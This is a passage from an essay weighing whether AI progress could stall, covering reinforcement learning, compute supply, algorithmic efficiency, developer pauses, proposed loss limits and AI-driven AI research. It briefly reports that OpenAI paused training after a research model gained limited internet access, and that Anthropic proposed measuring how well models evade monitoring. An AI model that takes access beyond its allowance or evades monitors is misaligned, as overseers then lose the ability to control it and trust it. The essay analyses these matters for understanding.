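| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 came from a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

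Reinforcement learning resembles the successful substitutes in other industries because it reused almost all the existing technology. Developers applied it to the same base models, using the same chips and data centres. It became competitive at scale within months, whereas heat-assisted recording needed new disks and heads and took more than two decades.

Some of the recent burst of AI progress may be temporary. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's training compute, the developer can give it 50 times as much without increasing the total, by raising its share to 50%. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total. Some forecasters therefore expect the burst to fade, because this gain is available only once, like Intel's gain from abandoning the Pentium 4's long pipeline.

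It isn't clear what would take over next. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Those algorithms haven't been found yet, so they don't meet even the laboratory grade of availability.

### Five levers that share one input

Developers have at least five ways to improve AI: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation at answer time, better algorithms and better data. Several have worked while another stalled. At OpenAI, pretraining paused and then resumed, and progress in between came from reinforcement learning.

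A model that uses more computation to answer a question can reason for longer or try again after a mistake. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around when reasoning models arrived. The exception was a benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. That fits the idea that the acceleration came partly from letting models do more work on each problem.

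Scaling inference could be expensive. Ord has argued that the hourly cost of running some models is already close to that of human workers. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposing view. A comment on it proposes that progress is unsustainable if the cost of completing the tasks doubles faster than their length does.

Better algorithms can replace a lot of hardware. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the small company Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese system, with about 50 times less compute. The run cost around $0.5 million. With compute growing fivefold a year, a 50-fold saving equals almost two and a half years of growth. The largest developers may already use similar methods, so they may not be able to save as much.

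A shortage of data limits reinforcement learning most on tasks where software can't check the answer. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so developers can produce huge numbers of training tasks in code and mathematics. They can't easily do this for choosing a research direction, because the result may take years to judge.

In the two-part model of Ge and colleagues, the levers' effects multiply, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If reasoning raised growth in time horizon from 3.3-fold to tenfold a year and then stopped contributing, growth would return to 3.3-fold a year. That is half the recent rate on a logarithmic scale, but still faster than any of the eight trends compared earlier.

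The bigger danger is a limit that affects every way of improving AI at once, as heat limited every way of raising clock frequency. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and answer-time reasoning all need the same chips, and researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. Epoch AI therefore expects slower compute growth to slow algorithmic progress as well. But the heat limit was nearly fixed, while the supply of compute is still growing, so a shortage of compute would slow all these kinds of improvement without stopping them.

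### Few suppliers but several developers

The AI supply chain is more concentrated than the disk industry. NVIDIA dominates datacentre GPUs, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Much of TSMC's equipment comes from a single Dutch company, ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver a machine. A war, an earthquake or an export ban could interrupt compute growth in a way that was impossible for airliners in 1960, when several companies could build them.

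Market concentration hasn't slowed GPU progress so far. Developers of AI models also compete hard, and a newcomer can still contribute, as Magic did on a small budget. AI progress is more vulnerable to a loss of funding. Disk makers' revenue shrank as flash improved, whereas AI companies' sales are rising, but these companies have committed to spending that depends on much higher sales later. A fall in investment before those sales arrive is probably the most ordinary way for AI progress to slow.

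### Pauses and proposed limits

Law and harm to others matter more for AI than in the earlier cases, because the developers themselves have stopped work over safety. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), training now runs without a live internet connection, and stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

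The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, far too short to count as a stall, and OpenAI released a new leading model in November. The pauses do show that a developer can stop, which makes a longer halt easier to imagine.

In November Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called on 30 November for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

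Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan agreed that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but he saw three problems with a limit on loss: loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, developers can change the measured loss by altering the training mix or the test format, and a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. He would combine several measures, including how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research, as oaoage reports.

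The history of stalled trends supports his objection. If developers held loss constant, they would have an incentive to improve capability in other ways, as chipmakers did with performance when clock frequency stalled. The four OpenAI models in the table show how much capability these other methods could add. The 1973 ban on supersonic flight had a related weakness, because it limited speed when people objected to the noise.

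A limit on loss could still delay AI progress. It would block one way of improving AI, and Pachocki's proposal already allows for measuring others. But no agreement exists yet, and one that left out a major developer would probably not last long.

### AI that does AI research

AI does more of its own research than any of the stalled technologies did. Computers have long helped engineers design better computers, and Kurzweil relied on this feedback, but people still made the important design decisions. AI models now write code, run experiments and propose changes to the next model. Alphabet reports that AI generates half of Google's new code.

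METR examined how much this matters at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

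Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and many of the redacted findings had more than one plausible interpretation.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist uses public data to suggest that Anthropic's progress may have sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, rather than because of AI research assistants. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If reinforcement learning caused the first acceleration and AI research assistants the second, the industry's pace should have doubled twice. Instead, each company sped up once, by about the same amount.

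This is a good objection, and the public data can't settle it. METR saw internal models and interviewed staff, so its judgment deserves some weight. Both causes could have contributed.

Even if AI is speeding up research, the effect has limits. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) describes a loop in which better models do more research, and the added research effort produces better models. The loop weakens if researchers have to wait for experiments. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction $w$ of the work is waiting that AI can't shorten, the speed-up can never exceed $1/w$. A twofold speed-up from AI would therefore mean that $w$ is less than one half. If $w$ is one fifth, research can't go more than five times as fast.

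Davidson concludes that the strongest claims about bottlenecks are wrong, but that a shortage of compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also have an advantage only in very large training runs, so faster research using small runs wouldn't find them. Feedback of this kind makes a stall less likely while other limits are distant, but it can't guarantee continued progress once they are close.

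### The arguments for and against a stall

The Lindy rule, which is based only on the age of a trend, implies about a one in five chance that AI scaling will end within two years. The evidence on AI itself gives reasons for both higher and lower estimates.

AI progress could stall because all the main ways of improving AI use compute, which has been growing much faster than the economy that pays for it. Each new stage of construction takes longer than the last, and investors could lose patience between stages. Reinforcement learning may be close to using up its one-time gain. Governments or developers could also decide to stop, and developers have already discussed how to do so.

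Progress may also be narrower than the usual charts suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. METR reported the same weakness in its November update. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI research depends on that kind of judgment, automating the rest of it will help less than the time-horizon chart implies.

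Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly rather than stall. They think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this slower adaptation will affect how soon AI changes society more than capabilities will. On that view, time horizon could keep rising while the amount of useful work done by AI lags behind.

The main evidence against a stall is the record since 2024. Forecasts that progress would soon slow have failed within months. Cotra, who assumed continued exponential growth, forecast that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought even that was much too conservative. When one source of progress slowed, another was available, and the first later recovered. A 50-fold saving from better algorithms suggests that developers can still get more out of existing chips.

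Some defenders of extrapolation also argue that calendar time predicts progress better than any account of its inputs. The commenter who compared time horizon with clock speed fitted Moore's Law to calendar time and to cumulative investment, and found that calendar time predicted it slightly better. But the commenter stopped the fit in 2010, about when the original version of Moore's Law broke down, and conceded that investment would probably have been the better predictor after that. Calendar time also predicted clock frequency very well until 2004.
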